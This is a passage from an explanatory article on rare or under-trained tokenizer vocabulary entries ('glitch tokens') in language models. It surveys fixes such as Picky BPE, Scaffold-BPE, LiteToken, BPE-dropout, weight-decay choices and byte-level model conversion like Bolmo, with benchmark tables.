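The simplest way to find rare vocabulary entries is to tokenize the model's training text and count how often each entry appears. Land and Bartolo also recommend training a small test model and checking its embeddings, or repeating the test with different text, which can reveal mistakes in how the developer prepared the training text.

A short training run needs a slightly different check from the one outsiders use. With the learning rate and weight decay from the earlier example, an unseen token's embedding still has 86% of its starting length after 5,000 steps ($e^{-0.15}\approx0.86$), so it may not stand out as short. But the developer, unlike an outsider with only the final weights, knows the starting values and can look for embeddings that have changed only by this shrinkage.

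### Tokenizers that discard leftover fragments

Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, describe a version of BPE, called Picky BPE, that can delete leftover tokens during tokenizer training. After each merge of $x_1$ and $x_2$, it calculates what share of each token's occurrences the merge has absorbed. For $x_1$, this is

$$\mathrm{IoS}(x_1)=\frac{f(x_1,x_2)}{f(x_1)},$$

where $f(x_1,x_2)$ is the frequency of the pair and $f(x_1)$ the frequency of the token just before the merge. If the share reaches a threshold such as 0.9, the program deletes the token and splits its remaining occurrences into smaller pieces.

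Suppose "ould" occurs 1,000 times: 450 times in "would", 350 in "could", 185 in "should" and 15 elsewhere. The merge that creates "would" absorbs 45% of the occurrences, so "ould" stays. The merge for "could" absorbs 350 of the remaining 550, or 64%, and "ould" stays again. The merge for "should" absorbs 185 of the last 200, or 92.5%, and the program deletes "ould". A deleted token can return later if its pieces become the most frequent pair again.

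The program continues until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, so other tokens fill the free places. The table shows the results for a joint English and German vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Ordinary BPE scored 0.431 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Threshold | Tokens removed | Share of vocabulary size | Fewer tokens for the same English text | COMET, English to German |
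|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 160 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.431 |
| 0.8 | 358 | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.431 |
| 0.7 | 588 | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.434 |
| 0.6 | 805 | 9.8% | 1.1% | 0.431 |

Compression improved slightly, and translation quality hardly changed. Most of the removed tokens were rare and had short embedding vectors in the trained translation models, while their replacements looked normal. Chizhov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the method on large language models.

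Lian, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Scaffold-BPE*, did test a similar method on language models. Their program needs no threshold because it sets a token aside as soon as it becomes rarer than the next pair to be merged. These "scaffold" tokens can still help to build longer ones, but they never appear in the model's input. For example, "zona" helps to build "Arizona", but if "zona" remains after merging, the tokenizer splits it into "zon" and "a".

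In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 6% were scaffold tokens. Replacing them raised the average token length from 3.879 to 3.889 bytes, a gain of 0.3%. Lian and colleagues trained models with 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and the new tokenizer improved results on all seven common-sense benchmarks at every size. For the largest model, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points. The smallest model also did better with the new tokenizer when the text used for training was the same for both tokenizers, so the small gain in compression does not explain the benefit.

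These results are encouraging for model quality but are weaker evidence about glitch tokens. The replacement tokens were on average only 76% more frequent than the scaffold tokens, so many scaffold tokens were probably common enough for a model to learn. The average doesn't show how many were rare.

Both methods also rely on counts from the tokenizer's own data, so neither can detect a string that is common there but missing from the model's training text. If GPT-2's developers had used Picky BPE, it would probably have deleted "oreAndOnline" and "InstoreAndOnline" but kept "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", the longest string in the chain. It would probably also have kept usernames such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". Developers who remove fragments therefore still need to match the tokenizer's data to the model's training text.

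Developers could also choose Unigram, which should leave fewer fragments because it starts with a large vocabulary and prunes it. But in Chizhov and colleagues' comparison, it used 14% more tokens than BPE for the same English text and 12% more for German.

LiteToken, Sun and colleagues' method, works with an existing tokenizer. It splits each leftover token, then merges the pieces again without using any leftovers. For example, " democr" and "atically" become " democratic" and "ally". This raised the number of tokens by 1.5% to 4.5% in sentences that contained a leftover. It also made models more tolerant of typing errors. Errors that produced a leftover token lowered Qwen3 8B's score on a question-answering test by 1.78 points with the original tokenizer and by 0.82 with LiteToken. Scores on standard benchmarks mostly fell by about half a point or less, although none of the models had been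 trained on the new splits.

### Giving rare tokens more practice

Developers can also keep a rare token and make sure the model learns it. BPE-dropout, a method from 2019, randomly skips some merges when it tokenizes the training text. The vocabulary doesn't change, but the model sees the same word split in different ways.

Randomly skipping merges should help most with leftover tokens. Suppose a word occurs 100,000 times in training, and its last merge joins a leftover token to an ending. If the tokenizer skips that merge 10% of the time, the model sees the leftover token about 10,000 times. But the method can't help with a username that never occurs in the training text, since there is no word to split.

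The measured benefits are small and come from translation experiments. Lian and colleagues used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. BPE-dropout raised the score from 29.31 to 29.50 for English to German and from 43.20 to 43.44 for English to French. When combined with Scaffold-BPE, it raised each score by only 0.02. This would make sense if both methods mainly help with the same leftover tokens, although differences this small could have other causes. In 2024, Land and Bartolo noted a lack of direct comparisons on state-of-the-art language models.

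Weight decay is the other setting that affects rare tokens, because it can shrink their embeddings between appearances. Developers can avoid this by applying decay only to the embeddings that a batch uses, as GPT-NeoX and Pythia do, or by not applying it to embeddings at all.

Land and Bartolo think the choice of whether to apply weight decay to embeddings probably affects how severe under-training becomes, but they knew of no systematic tests in recent large models. GPT-NeoX combined matched data with gentler decay, so some of its advantage over OLMo v1.7, which applied decay to its embeddings, may come from the decay setting. Under either setting, the model learns nothing about a token that never appears in training. Without decay, such a token's embedding keeps its random starting values, which also makes the token harder to find.

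### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes doesn't need a large learned vocabulary. Byteification, a method published in *Nature* in October 2026, converts existing models to read bytes. It takes less than 1% of the usual training and largely preserves a model's performance, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an announcement from LMU Munich, one of the universities involved.

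*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, explains how to convert a token-based model to work on bytes. A small network reads the bytes and groups them into patches, which are usually about as long as the old tokens. The main part of the original model processes the patches, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. The researchers first trained only the new parts, on 9.8 billion tokens of text, to imitate the old tokenizer and embeddings, and then trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion.

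The table compares Bolmo 7B with Olmo 3 7B, the model they converted.

| Tests | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and changing characters | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Written answers to questions | 72.4 | 70.9 |

The largest loss is in mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the extra training itself, since Olmo 3 also changed when they trained it further without converting it. Character exercises in the training text helped with the spelling tests, but Bolmo still did better than an Olmo 3 trained on the same exercises.

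According to the Taiwanese news report *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進* (何, 2026), the *Nature* study also converted Qwen3 and Llama 3. On the character tests, Bolmo scored 78.1 and Olmo 3 scored 54.3. The largest models had about 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet clear how well the method works on much larger ones.

Converted models can also be slower. Bolmo's training text had about 4.4 bytes per old token, but Bolmo 7B generates text faster than Olmo 3 only when its patches average about 6.6 bytes. Developers can train it to use longer patches, but this lowers its quality somewhat.

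A model that writes one byte at a time seems unlikely to have another glitch token like " SolidGoldMagikarp" among its output tokens. It spells out a username with bytes it has written many times before, so it doesn't need a separate output embedding for the whole name. Unreachable output tokens and output tokens left over from merging disappear for the same reason.

On the input side, however, Bolmo keeps the old embedding table. For each byte $x_i$, it adds two embeddings:

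$$e_i=T_{\text{byte}}(x_i)+T_{\text{suffix}}(x_{\le i}).$$

The second embedding belongs to the longest entry in the old vocabulary that ends at that byte. If "kixo" was in the old vocabulary, the model adds its embedding when it reaches the "o". An under-trained embedding could therefore still disturb the converted model, though this is an inference from the design. The effect would depend on the old model's training. If weight decay had shrunk the embedding to almost nothing, adding it would make little difference.

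The embeddings of leftover fragments should improve during the conversion. If the old vocabulary contains " practition", the model uses that embedding every time it reads the "n" in "practitioner", so the embedding gets the training it lacked. Names that don't appear in the conversion text get no such training. Developers who want to rule out the problem can drop the old embedding table, since Minixhofer and colleagues say a larger network for reading bytes can generally achieve the same performance.

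Any byte-level model can still misunderstand a character from a rare script, because the character may consist of common bytes in a combination the model has hardly ever seen. The model should be able to copy the character byte by byte, however. The thirteen bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8 remain untrained, but a service can reject any input that contains them.

Byte-level models have spread slowly because developers had to train them from scratch. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, says this was costly and made it hard to keep up with improvements in other models. Converting an existing model costs less, and later training of the original model can carry over to the converted one. When the researchers added the weight changes from an instruction-trained version of Olmo 3 to Bolmo, its score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4% with no further training.

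Training from scratch may also be getting more efficient. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I*, published in October 2026, describes a model that learns directly from bytes and matches an open model with 3 billion parameters while using a tenth of the computing and data. A model trained this way has no old embedding table to inherit faults from.

### Why developers still reuse vocabularies

Lost efficiency is not a good reason to keep faulty tokens. Pickled ML found that existing ways of building tokenizers are often within 1% of the best possible compression, and notes that a slightly larger vocabulary can make up for lower efficiency. Useless entries also waste parameters. Sun and colleagues estimate that a Qwen vocabulary with 10% useless entries wastes 2.6% of the parameters in a model with 600 million parameters and 0.5% in one with 32 billion.

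Building a vocabulary doesn't take much computing, as Tong and colleagues showed. Changing the vocabulary of an existing model takes more work, because the old embeddings belong to the old entries. The developer has to find suitable embeddings for the new entries and usually train the model further. So a company that builds on another company's model, as Rakuten did with Mistral's, tends to keep the model's existing vocabulary and add to it.

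Developers who train a new model from scratch have more freedom, but they often reuse a vocabulary too, probably because existing software already supports the tokenizer and they know that it works. Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, uses GPT-2's vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo confirmed 103 under-trained tokens in it. OpenAI kept GPT-4o's basic vocabulary for GPT-5, even though the press had already reported on its Chinese spam phrases.

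A developer in this position can still avoid most of the harm. Before training, they can count how often each old entry occurs in the new training text and list those that are too rare. The tokenizer can then work as usual and split any listed token into smaller ones at the end, as LiteToken does. This leaves the merge rules intact, so longer tokens such as "Infrastructure" can still form. The model learns to read the pieces because it trains on the split text from the beginning. The developer has to publish the modified tokenizer with the model, since running the model with the original one would bring the untrained tokens back.
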